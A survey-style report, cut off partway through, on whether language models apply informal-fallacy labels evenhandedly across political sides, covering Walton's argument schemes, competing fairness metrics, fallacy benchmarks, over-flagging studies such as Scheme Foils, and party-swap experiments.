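# Do language models apply fallacy labels evenhandedly across political sides?

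## Informal fallacies and what evenhanded labelling means

An informal fallacy is an argument that fails because of its content or use, not its logical form. Common examples are appeals to unqualified authorities, personal attacks on an opponent and slippery-slope arguments. Teachers of critical thinking have students look for fallacies in speeches and newspaper columns. People can now ask a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, to do the same. The model returns a fallacy label, which is a judgment that an argument is fallacious, usually with the name of the fallacy.

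In politics, calling an argument a fallacy can discredit it without anyone having to answer it. A model that applied fallacy labels more readily to one party's arguments than to the other's would favor one side, even if its labels appeared to be only about reasoning. Testing for this requires defining both fallacy and even treatment. Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument fallacious, and even treatment has at least three definitions, which can contradict one another.

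### Argument schemes and critical questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. Formal fallacies have an invalid logical form that a logician can write in symbols. Informal fallacies are hard to define this way, because a good argument and a bad one can have the same form.

The philosopher Douglas Walton built an account around this resemblance. An argument scheme, in Walton's sense, is a reusable pattern of everyday reasoning, such as arguing from expert opinion, from analogy or from consequences. People use every scheme well on some occasions and badly on others. Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions, which are checks that an argument of that pattern must pass to be acceptable. The scheme for expert opinion runs: E is an expert in a field; E asserts a claim A in that field;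 so A is plausibly true. Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, lists six questions for it:

1. How credible is E as an expert?
2. Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. What did E actually say that implies A?
4. Is E personally trustworthy?
5. Does A agree with what other experts say?
6. Does E's statement rest on evidence?

In one invented argument, a columnist writes that a Republican governor's tax plan will raise wages because a labour economist who has modelled the plan says so and her colleagues' estimates agree. In a second, the columnist writes that the plan will raise wages because the host of a popular talk show says so. Both arguments use the scheme for expert opinion and reach the same conclusion, so they have the same political valence, meaning the side that the conclusion favours. The first passes the critical questions, as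 far as anyone can tell from the column. The second fails question 1, and textbooks call it a fallacious appeal to authority. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) uses a similar pair about climate, one citing a climatologist and the other a talk-show host.

Even the good version does not prove its conclusion. Walton calls such reasoning defeasible, meaning that it supports the conclusion for now but new information can overturn it. The burden of proof also depends on which critical question is asked. If someone asks question 1, 2, 3 or 6 and gets no adequate answer, the argument fails. Questions 4 and 5 defeat it only if the critic brings evidence, for instance that the economist is dishonest or that other economists disagree.

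Because of that detail, a labeller that presumed one party's experts to be biased, but waited for evidence before doubting the other party's, would be shifting the burden of proof for one side only. Question 5 is especially troublesome, because experts disagree about many policies and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts it as an error to rely on only some of the authorities when they are divided. The column may not show whether economists agree about the tax plan. The labeller then has to judge this from other information, and its political assumptions can affect that judgment even if it understands the scheme perfectly.

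Walton matches twelve common fallacies to schemes in this way, including the personal attack (*ad hominem*), the slippery slope, the appeal to popular opinion and the false analogy. Other fallacies, such as equivocation, do not fit any particular scheme. It is also unclear which faulty appeals to expert opinion are fallacies. Walton gives the example of a film star who recommends a skin cream. If the advertiser presents her as an expert and she is not one, the argument has a false premise, which Walton hesitates to call a fallacy. If she is an expert in the wrong field, an unstated assumption of the scheme fails, and calling the argument a fallacy is easier to defend. By that strict reading, the talk-show host is a doubtful case, though it is a fallacy under both the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition and Singh and colleagues' usage.

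### Valid, sound and fallacious

Logicians use "valid" more narrowly than most people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. One of the encyclopedia's examples is that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is unsound because its premises are false.

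Whether an argument is fallacious is a separate question from whether it is valid. The economist argument about the tax plan is deductively invalid, since economists can be wrong, but it commits no fallacy. An argument can also be valid and still fallacious. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately gave the example of arguing that free speech benefits the state because it serves the community's interest that everyone be free to speak. The premise and conclusion make the same claim in different words, so the argument is valid, but it begs the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that invalidity is a poor test of fallacy, because it rules out good arguments that were never meant as deductions and misses question-begging. Researchers who build collections of labelled arguments often call the acceptable ones "valid" when they mean only that nobody judged them fallacious. Calling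 an argument that passes its critical questions "non-fallacious" avoids this confusion.

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. The argument "All popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope" is invalid, but its conclusion was true in his lifetime. The talk-show host may also be right about wages. The Internet Encyclopedia warns against rejecting a conclusion just because one argument for it is flawed. Counting the fallacies on each side of a debate therefore doesn't show which side has the better policy. The opposite mistake, which psychologists call belief bias, is to judge reasoning by whether its conclusion seems believable. A labeller with political leanings could easily make this mistake.

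### Doubts about the labels themselves

Some philosophers would drop fallacy labels altogether. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) pose a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If a critic defines a fallacy strictly, as a claim that the conclusion must follow, the inference is clearly bad, but hardly anyone argues that way. If the critic loosens the definition to fit what people actually say, it covers many arguments, but many of them are reasonable. For example, many people rightly believe that a manufacturer's funding of a drug trial is a reason for caution, though few believe it means the trial must be wrong. Their argument is reasonable even though it has the structure of a personal attack.

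Boudry restated the case for general readers in *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion. When he asked his students to find fallacies in newspapers and debates, they began to see them everywhere, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. A language model asked to find fallacies is in much the same position, though whether it reacts the same way is an empirical question.

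Walton's account already accepts much of this, since it treats the schemes as legitimate and uses critical questions to judge each argument. Boudry and colleagues reply that this leaves almost all of the task of identifying fallacies undone. Their objection is reasonable, and it matters for fairness. If arguments run along a continuum from strong to weak, a labeller must choose a threshold, and it can apply a stricter one to one side.

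The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have a rival theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that measures an argument's strength by probability. The result depends partly on how likely the listener thought the conclusion was beforehand, so two people with different political beliefs could rate the same argument differently without either making a mistake. Asking critical questions does not remove such disagreement, but it at least requires both people to say what they disagree about, such as the expert's credentials or the state of professional opinion.

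### How a model produces a fallacy label

Labelling combines detection (deciding whether an argument is fallacious) and classification (naming the fallacy). A model can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it may correctly identify an appeal to authority in a speech but label it a fallacy even though the authority is a good one. Singh and colleagues report that models do confuse argument schemes with fallacies in this way.

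The user gets a label by writing a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language with the argument attached. Singh and colleagues used a short prompt that listed eight fallacy types, from appeal to authority to slippery slope, and told the model to reply with only the label that fit the argument, or "none" if the argument committed no fallacy. A second version asked only whether the argument committed a logical fallacy, yes or no. Researchers call both prompts zero-shot because they contain no worked examples.

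Longer prompts are common. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, built theirs from six parts: a persona (the world's leading expert), some background on a theory of fallacy, instructions, an answer format, the question and the argument. The theory was pragma-dialectics, which competes with Walton's and defines a fallacy as a breach of one of ten rules for reasonable discussion. They tested variations of the prompt on three older GPT models, using 86 textbook-style fallacies. GPT-4o named the broken rule and explained it correctly in 13% of cases with the basic prompt, in 39% when the prompt also set out the ten rules, and in 86% when it included a textbook's worked reasoning. Every argument was fallacious, so the figures measure classification but not false alarms. Because the wording of a prompt can change a single model's results this much, a comparison of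 two political sides has to keep the wording fixed.

### Three standards of evenhandedness

Suppose a model has labelled many arguments from two sides, A and B. Its labelling could be evenhanded in any of three senses.

Under *equal flag rates*, the model flags the same share of each side's arguments as fallacious. This is the easiest standard to check, since it only requires counting flags and arguments.

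*Equal error rates.* The model makes mistakes equally often on both sides. Checking this requires an answer key, usually the judgments of human annotators. Two rates matter:

detection rate = fallacious arguments flagged ÷ all fallacious arguments

false-positive rate = non-fallacious arguments flagged ÷ all non-fallacious arguments

A model meets the standard only if both rates are the same for A and for B. For example, a model fails if it catches the same share of bad arguments on each side but wrongly flags a much larger share of B's good ones.

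Evenhanded labelling can mean that a model gives an argument the same verdict when the political sides are swapped. To test this, a researcher swaps the sides in an argument and compares the two verdicts. If the model finds no fallacy in a column about a Republican governor's tax plan, it should find none in the same column about a Democratic governor's plan.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal version of the swap standard for software that scores online comments for toxicity. One such program gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The criterion requires |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, where f(x) is the score for a text, f(x′) is the score for its swapped version and ε is the largest acceptable difference. For a yes-or-no fallacy label the tolerance is zero, so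 the verdicts must match. A researcher can use this test to detect uneven labelling without knowing the correct labels, which is an advantage if Boudry and colleagues are right that the line between good and bad arguments is blurry. However, the swap must leave the quality of the reasoning unchanged, and Garg and colleagues warn that some swaps do not.

### A worked example

Suppose each side produces 1,000 arguments, of which 200 are fallacious on side A and 300 on side B. A labeller has the same detection rate (80%) and false-positive rate (10%) on both sides.

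| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious arguments | 200 | 300 |
| Non-fallacious arguments | 800 | 700 |
| Correct flags (80% of the fallacious) | 160 | 240 |
| False flags (10% of the non-fallacious) | 80 | 70 |
| All flags | 240 | 310 |
| Share of arguments flagged | 24% | 31% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 23% |

The labeller meets the standard of equal error rates exactly, but it fails the standard of equal flag rates because it flags B seven percentage points more often than A. B's supporters can object to that gap, while A's supporters can object that one in three flags against their side is wrong, compared with fewer than one in four against B.

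Forcing the flag counts to match would make the labeller treat the two sides less evenly. To bring A up to 310 flags with the same detection rate, it would have to wrongly flag 150 of A's good arguments instead of 80, which raises A's false-positive rate to almost 19%. To bring B down to 240 flags with the same false-positive rate, it would have to catch only 170 of B's 300 fallacies, a detection rate of 57%. A labeller that is better than chance can have both equal flag rates and equal error rates only when the two sides have the same share of fallacious arguments.

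The conflict over wrong flags has a well-known precedent in criminal justice. COMPAS is a risk score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could hold at once, and why. Put in terms of fallacy labels, her equation reads:

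false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − c) ÷ c] × detection rate

Here p is the share of a side's arguments that are fallacious, and c is the share of flags that are correct. For side A, p is 0.2 and c is two thirds, so the equation gives the share of good arguments wrongly flagged as 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. For side B, p is 0.3 and c is about 0.77, and the result is again 10%. If the two error rates are equal across sides but p differs, c must differ too, unless the labeller makes no mistakes. For B's flags to be wrong as often as A's, with detection still at 80%, the labeller would have to wrongly flag 17% of B's good arguments. The groups in the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed also had different underlying rates, with 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffending.

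The swap standard also differs from equal error rates, and Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier may satisfy one and completely fail the other. Imagine a labeller that ignores party names but wrongly flags 20% of good appeals to expert opinion and no other good arguments. Half of A's 800 good arguments cite experts, and a tenth of B's 700 do. The labeller then wrongly flags 80 of A's good arguments, or 10%, and 14 of B's, or 2%. Swapping the party names in any argument would not change its label, so the labeller passes every swap test even though it wrongly flags A's good arguments at five times the rate of B's. Conversely, a labeller could be harsh on A's expert appeals and lenient on A's analogies, and do the reverse for B. Its error rates could then be equal for both parties even though some labels changed with the party name.

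Which failure matters most depends on how people use the labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this general point using other examples. Missed cases may matter most in a screening test that only triggers a second look, while false positives may matter most in a decision to detain someone. By the same reasoning, an editor who uses a model to pick out passages for closer reading can tolerate some false flags, but a website that prints "fallacy" beside a politician's words has more reason to insist on equal false-positive rates across political sides.

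A gap in fallacy counts cannot by itself settle whether a labeller is biased. If it flags 240 of 1,000 arguments from one side and 310 of 1,000 from the other, the gap is about three and a half standard errors. That is too large to blame on chance, but it doesn't show why the rates differ. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that even an unbiased social media policy will penalise one side more if people on that side share more misinformation. They draw partly on data from 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election.

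The same counts can also come from a biased labeller. Suppose each side has 200 fallacious and 800 non-fallacious arguments, and the labeller catches 160 of the fallacies on each side. It wrongly flags 80 of A's non-fallacious arguments and 150 of B's. The totals are again 240 and 310, but B's false-positive rate is almost twice A's.

An answer key would normally distinguish these two situations, unless the people who wrote it share the labeller's lean. Suppose the annotators wrongly mark 100 of B's good arguments as fallacious, so that their key shows 300 fallacious arguments and 700 good ones. If the labeller flags 80 of those 100 and 70 of the other 700, then on both sides it flags 80% of the arguments the key marks as fallacious and 10% of those it marks as good. It passes the test of equal error rates even though it wrongly flags 150 of B's good arguments. A swap test might catch this,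 since it uses no key, provided the labeller is reacting to the party and not to a habit of argument more common on side B.

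## Benchmark tests of how well models detect fallacies

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key, used to score different models on the same task. In a fallacy benchmark, the items are arguments, and the key names the fallacy in each, if there is one. Comparing a model's error rates across political sides also requires a record of which side each argument favours, which the main benchmarks lack. They also contain very few good arguments that resemble fallacies, so a model can score well on them and still mislabel many such arguments as fallacies.

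### How researchers built the main datasets

Jin, Lalwani and colleagues built the LOGIC dataset for *Logical Fallacy Detection* (2022). They copied most of the examples from three student quiz websites and collected the rest by hand from similar sites. Most examples are a sentence or two long, and some are political. One, labeled false causality, blames Republicans for recessions because severe recessions have followed Republican presidencies. Another argues that killing fetuses is immoral because killing an innocent human being is immoral and fetuses are innocent human beings. It is labeled equivocation, which means using a word in two senses. An opponent of abortion would answer that "human being" has the same sense throughout, in which case the argument is valid and the dispute is over whether fetuses are innocent human beings, so the label depends on a contested moral view.

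LOGIC and its companion set, LogicClimate, contain no non-fallacious arguments, so nobody can measure false positives with either dataset alone. For LogicClimate, two annotators marked fallacies in climate news articles listed by the fact-checking website Climate Feedback. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) added "valid" sentences from SNLI, a dataset made for a different task. This is a weak test because a model may be able to tell SNLI sentences from quiz questions by style or subject, without judging any reasoning.

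Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, merged the LOGIC and LogicClimate material with Reddit comments, news articles and American political debates. They discarded the existing labels and annotated 200 of the texts from scratch, discussing each fallacious passage together. When they thought more than one label was defensible, they accepted all of them. For example, they accepted either false causality or causal oversimplification for the argument that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will win the next one. The 203 labeled passages received 268 acceptable labels, and for 14 of those passages "no fallacy" was one of them.

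Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) built the *CoCoLoFa* dataset by paying people to write fallacies. The 143 crowd workers read news articles and wrote comments on them, using either an assigned fallacy, such as a slippery slope, or none. GPT-4 suggested improvements, but the workers had to type the comments themselves. Each comment was labeled according to its assignment, whether or not the writer had carried it out successfully. Two experts checked 237 of the comments and found 12 that looked like fallacies but were sound. The articles cover contentious subjects such as police brutality, free speech and COVID-19, but few concern American party politics, and only 0.2% of those in the training set fall under the topic "U.S. politics".

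| Dataset | Texts | Fallacy types | Fallacious | Non-fallacious | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | Quiz questions | 13 | 2,449 | 0 | Teaching websites |
| MAFALDA (annotated part) | Reddit, quizzes, climate news, debates | 23 | 137 | 63 | Discussion among five researchers |
| CoCoLoFa | Comments on news articles | 8 | 4,576 | 3,130 | The writer's assignment |

### Scores up to 2024

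Researchers usually summarise detection with an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The false-positive rate does not appear in this formula, and many papers leave it out.

Early language models were poor at identifying fallacies. Jin and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3, without any worked examples, scored 12.2% when naming the fallacies in LOGIC, compared with 12.0% for random guessing. A year later, Helwe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on MAFALDA. It scored an F1 of 0.63 for deciding whether text was fallacious, compared with 0.44 for random labels, but only 0.14 for naming the exact fallacy. Four human volunteers who labelled 20 of the texts averaged 0.75 and 0.19 on the same two tasks. The naming scores on MAFALDA are low partly because the model and the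 volunteers had to choose among 23 types and mark the right sentences.

Yeh and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, again without worked examples. They also had an expert label 500 real comments from the New York Times website. The expert found many fallacies outside CoCoLoFa's eight types, so the researchers scored the model twice, counting those comments first as fallacious and then as non-fallacious.

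| Test set | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 72% | 88% | 0.79 |
| Reddit comments | 59% | 90% | 0.71 |
| LOGIC | – | 86% | – |
| LogicClimate | – | 37% | – |
| New York Times, all fallacies | 52% | 75% | 0.61 |
| New York Times, eight types only | 21% | 84% | 0.34 |

GPT-4o detected most of the fallacies in the quiz examples but barely a third of those in climate journalism. The model received the climate sentences without the surrounding article, which may explain part of the drop.

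The CoCoLoFa row also implies a false-positive rate of about 52%, despite GPT-4o's F1 of 0.79. The test set has 481 fallacious comments and 317 non-fallacious ones. At a detection rate of 88%, GPT-4o caught about 423 fallacies. If those were 72% of its flags, it raised about 588 flags, and the other 165 fell on non-fallacious comments.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly improved how well models name fallacies. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) added counterarguments, explanations and the arguer's goals to the prompt. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) report in *Beyond Logical Forms* that this method was 49% accurate on LOGIC, while their own reached 74%. They had OpenAI's o4-mini extract recurring patterns from LOGIC's training examples, such as inferring that something must be good because many people support it. They then gave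 each model the list along with the argument.

| Model | Accuracy with fallacy names only | Accuracy with patterns added |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55.8% | 64.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 60.5% | 68.5% |

The best result, 74.2%, came from o4-mini when the prompt also included similar examples with explanations. All six models were at least a year old when the study appeared in June 2026, so newer ones may do better. Some of the errors are also debatable. When Papadopulos and colleagues let o4-mini list its five closest patterns, the official answer was among them 88.5% of the time. In one example, a doctor defends a drug by saying it has long been standard practice in the department. The official answer is irrelevant authority, while o4-mini's first answer was appeal to popularity.

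Since every argument in LOGIC is fallacious, these figures don't show how often the models would flag a good argument. The same problem affects the study's most political material, a set of US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. Given only the fallacy names, o4-mini labelled 67% of the fallacious passages correctly, slightly more than the 62.5% a program would score by always answering "emotional language", the most common class. With similar examples in the prompt, the model reached 82%. Papadopulos and colleagues pool the candidates of both parties in one score.

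Presidential debates could in principle support a comparison by party, because each candidate's party is known and there is enough material. A competition described in *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (2025) used 18,925 debate items for detection alone.

### Over-flagging

Over-flagging means labelling good arguments as fallacious. Singh (2026) studied it in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a paper for the student workshop of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Singh collected 150 good and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the good ones contained phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore".

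Singh first fine-tuned (further trained) DeBERTa, a small language model that outputs a label instead of text, on CoCoLoFa. When tested, it wrongly flagged 64% of the good arguments. Singh then added 703 pairs of short, similarly worded arguments to the training data, with only one good argument in each pair. For instance, from the fact that a man hasn't eaten in 12 hours, the good argument concludes that he is probably hungry, and the bad one concludes that he is a terrible guitar player. After this training, the false-positive rate fell to 26.7%, and the detection rate rose from 84% to 95%.

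The workshop paper also shows how much the wording of a prompt matters. Singh gave the same 300 arguments to two of Meta's Llama models with three prompts. The first asked the model to classify the argument as valid or as a fallacy, with a short definition of each. The second included four worked examples. The third asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy, as a casual user might.

| False-positive rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
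|---|---|---|
| Choice of "valid" or "fallacy", with definitions | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| Four worked examples | 20.7% | 34.0% |
| Simple question | 54.0% | 74.0% |

Both models caught at least 98% of the fallacies with every prompt, so the wording affected almost only how often they flagged fallacies that weren't there. Singh suspects that safety training makes models wary of assertive reasoning, but did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that models are more likely to answer yes when the question mentions only fallacies.

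These results come from a single training run of each DeBERTa version and a small test set that Singh selected and lightly reworded. Singh also lists ad hominem and straw man among CoCoLoFa's eight fallacy types, but neither is one of them, so the added pairs may have taught DeBERTa about fallacies it had never seen. Even after the extra training, DeBERTa still tended to make errors relevant to politics, treating reasonable concerns about a source's funding as personal attacks and well-supported warnings about consequences as slippery slopes.

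### The Scheme Foils study

In another paper, from September 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed that models over-flag because benchmarks reward them for recognising an argument scheme rather than for judging whether the arguer has used it well. If nearly every appeal to an expert in a dataset is fallacious, a model can do well by flagging all of them.

Two annotators examined 183 texts labeled non-fallacious in four datasets, looking for good arguments that use the same scheme as one of the fallacies. They found three: one of 30 in CoCoLoFa, one of 30 in a Reddit dataset, one of 63 in MAFALDA and none of 60 in Argotario, which was collected through an online game. The rest were arguments of other kinds or not arguments at all. In Argotario, 65% of the sample was questions, fragments and other material that a model could easily label non-fallacious.

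The team then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supply the missing arguments by writing two for each fallacious comment they took from CoCoLoFa. The scheme-matched argument had to reach the same conclusion with the same scheme, but pass the critical question that the original failed. The wrong-scheme argument had to be a good argument on the same topic with a different scheme. Suppose a comment calls for a ban on a pesticide because a famous actor says it is dangerous. The scheme-matched version would cite a toxicologist. The wrong-scheme version might generalise from tests in several hundred gardens.

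Gemini wrote each argument from scratch instead of editing the original, so that a detector could not react to leftover wording. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, filtered out arguments that did not use the intended scheme or, in the scheme-matched set, changed the conclusion. This left 655 scheme-matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa, and 387 scheme-matched and 389 wrong-scheme arguments based on the Reddit data. The team released them as Scheme Foils.

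The main detector was ModernBERT, another small model that outputs labels. The team trained one version on CoCoLoFa and another on Reddit comments, and tested each on arguments from the source it was trained on. They also asked three general-purpose language models to name the fallacy in the CoCoLoFa arguments or answer "none", without giving them worked examples.

| Detector | Flags on the dataset's own non-fallacious texts | Flags on scheme-matched arguments | Flags on wrong-scheme arguments | Difference in use of the original fallacy's name |
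|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 40.9 points |
| ModernBERT, Reddit | 5.7% | 62.0% | 60.2% | 32.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 74.1% | 31.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 90.4% | 45.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | not reported | 25.5 points |

The last column bears on why ModernBERT flagged the new arguments. Gemini wrote both the scheme-matched and the wrong-scheme arguments, so if machine authorship or greater difficulty than ordinary comments explained the labels, both sets should have received similar ones. Instead, ModernBERT gave the original fallacy's name to scheme-matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments. It labelled the wrong-scheme arguments by the scheme they actually used 85.9% of the time, and by the original scheme only 0.4% of the time. In the invented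 case, it would label the toxicologist version an appeal to authority and the garden tests a hasty generalisation.

Three human annotators reviewed 72 of the scheme-matched arguments, and a majority judged 67 of them good. ModernBERT flagged 30 (57%) of the 53 good arguments from CoCoLoFa, so bad test items explain little of the rise. The team also gathered 13 scheme-matched arguments that people had written before the study. ModernBERT flagged seven of them, compared with 21 of 110 good arguments that used none of the eight schemes. One of the seven cited the scientific consensus on climate change, and the model labeled it an appeal to the majority.

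Singh and colleagues say that their two sets of arguments differ only in scheme, but the prompts for Gemini differed in other ways. For the wrong-scheme set, Gemini had to write an argument that a reader would recognise as the new type, and it could change the conclusion. A separate panel found only 77.5% of a sample of these arguments to be good. Both facts may help explain why ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of the set. A model trained on CoCoLoFa may also flag the lone toxicologist because of the definition it learned. Under the instructions for the dataset's writers, relying on "only one opinion" counted as an appeal to authority, even if the person was an expert.

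The results for the language models are more mixed. Both Claude models flagged scheme-matched arguments about 13 points more often than the dataset's own non-fallacious comments, but for Qwen the difference was negligible. When asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy, yes or no, all three models flagged scheme-matched arguments less often than the non-fallacious comments: Sonnet 5 by 7.7 points, Qwen by 25.6 and Haiku 4.5 by 33.2. These models clearly associate schemes with the names of fallacies, but whether that produces extra false flags depends on the question. The team also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so results may differ with it on.

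### The Touché 2026 shared task

One benchmark tries to include good arguments that are hard to tell apart from fallacies. It comes from Touché, a series of competitions in which research teams run their software on the same argument data. In the 2026 task (*Fallacy Detection 2026*, 2026), teams had to decide whether a Reddit argument was fallacious, then name the fallacy or, if there was none, classify the argument's scheme. The organisers chose each non-fallacious argument, such as a legitimate appeal to an authority, because it resembled a particular fallacy.

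Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa-trained ModernBERT on the 473 non-fallacious arguments in this collection. The model wrongly flagged 26.2% of them as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of the non-fallacious comments in the older Reddit dataset and 42.9% of the scheme-matched arguments that Gemini wrote from Reddit material. Choosing good arguments that look like fallacies therefore makes a test harder, but writing them for the purpose makes it harder still.

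However, only 15% of the Touché arguments that ModernBERT flagged got the name of the fallacy they resembled. Picking one of the eight names at random would give 12.5%, so there is little sign that the model was reacting to the scheme the organisers had in mind for these arguments. One reason may be that the organisers judged resemblance by eye rather than by critical questions. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary writing than in arguments that Gemini wrote to display a given scheme.

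### How far human annotators agree

All of these error rates depend on human labels. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how well annotators agree, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Helwe and colleagues report that kappa was about 0.5 for an earlier dataset of Reddit comments, and that a similar measure ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 for American political debates. Among people who marked propaganda techniques in news articles, agreement was initially 0.26, on another scale, and rose to 0.60 after they discussed their differences.

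Experts do not agree much better. The two who checked CoCoLoFa had doctorates in linguistics, and their average kappa was 0.47. For the judgment that a comment contained no fallacy, it was 0.28, and most of their disagreements were over whether a comment was fallacious at all, not which fallacy it contained. One commenter on abortion law argued that lawmakers should follow the majority because that is what democracy is about. One expert labelled this a fallacy, and the other considered it a legitimate point about the meaning of democracy. On 250 of the New York Times comments, the kappa between two experts was 0.22. Singh reports a much higher kappa of 0.77 for 60 of the 300 Reddit arguments, but Singh had chosen and reworded those examples to make the labels clear.

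Disagreement on this scale can greatly change a model's apparent error rate. Yeh and colleagues scored GPT-4o on the 250 New York Times comments against two versions of the answer key. When a comment counted as fallacious if either expert said so, 92% of the model's flags were correct. When both experts had to agree, 50% of the same flags were correct. If annotators labeled one party's arguments fallacious more readily than the other's, they could create or hide a gap of the same size between the parties in the model's apparent error rate.

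The annotators' politics therefore matter, but the datasets don't record them. Helwe and colleagues write that the five people who labelled MAFALDA hold diverse political convictions, but describe them only by nationality, gender, native language, education and occupation. Three are French, one is Lebanese and one is German, and all work in computer science. Yeh and colleagues describe their experts by their qualifications. They acknowledge that crowd workers' opinions may not be typical and that GPT-4's suggestions may have been politically slanted. Singh and colleagues describe their annotators as undergraduate volunteers.

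MAFALDA offers one small reason for caution about political text. One of its sentences denies that reasonable regulations lead to the government keeping lists and coming after gun owners. The four volunteers each gave it a different label, such as ad populum or false causality, but the official key lists no fallacy.

The published results for MAFALDA, CoCoLoFa and Scheme Foils do not separate errors by political side, and Touché's data have no field for it. So these benchmarks do not directly measure whether models wrongly flag one side more than the other.

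### How scheme use could produce a political gap

The Scheme Foils results suggest one way a gap between political sides could arise, though no study described here has tested it. If a detector reacts to a scheme rather than to its misuse, the side that uses that scheme more often will receive more false flags, even if the detector has no political preference.

The size of the effect depends on two differences. Let *s* be the share of a side's good arguments that use one of the schemes the detector reacts to. Let *m* be the false-positive rate on those arguments and *n* the rate on all other good arguments. Then:

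false-positive rate for a side = s × m + (1 − s) × n

gap between sides A and B = (s for A − s for B) × (m − n)

In the small sample of naturally occurring arguments, ModernBERT's *m* is roughly 54% and its *n* is roughly 19%. Suppose that 40% of A's good arguments and 20% of B's use these schemes. The detector would then wrongly flag about 33% of A's good arguments and 26% of B's, a gap of seven points. With Sonnet 5's figures from the CoCoLoFa material, *m* exceeds *n* by only 13.5 points, and the gap shrinks to under three. For Qwen it almost disappears. If the user asks a plain yes-or-no question, all three language models would wrongly flag a smaller share of A's good arguments than of B's. The inference is therefore strongest for small trained classifiers and for prompts that ask for the name of a fallacy.

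A gap could also arise if both sides use such schemes equally often but prefer different ones. ModernBERT's tendency to use the original fallacy's name ranged from 10.7 points for appeals to nature to 73.1 points for the most affected type. If one party's supporters relied on a heavily flagged scheme and the other's on a lightly flagged one, the model would flag the first group's arguments more often, and a swap test would not reveal the gap.

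None of these studies counts how often each side uses each scheme in good arguments. A researcher could start with the 655 scheme-matched CoCoLoFa arguments in the public Scheme Foils collection, record which side each one favours, if any, and compare the false-positive rates for the two sides. This would show whether a detector treats the two sides' arguments differently when both use their schemes well. To estimate the gap in practice, the researcher would also need a sample of real political arguments and annotators from both sides to judge which ones are good.

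## Experiments that swap the parties in the same argument

The main fallacy benchmarks do not record which side an argument favours, so researchers comparing the sides have to write matched arguments. Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, did this with short arguments about American and Swiss politicians. They asked models whether each inference was valid, not which fallacy it committed, so their results are indirect evidence about how models apply fallacy labels. No published experiment appears to measure how often models wrongly call each side's good arguments fallacious.

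### How Gubelmann and Karray built the test

Half of their arguments are formal inferences, whose validity depends only on their form. In one, every Republican is a superior politician to every Democrat, Nikki Haley is a Republican and Kamala Harris is a Democrat, so Haley is a superior politician to Harris. The first premise is absurdly strong, but the conclusion follows from the premises. In an invalid version, the first premise is that every Republican is *taller* than every Democrat, but the conclusion is the same. The left-leaning version swaps the parties and the politicians.

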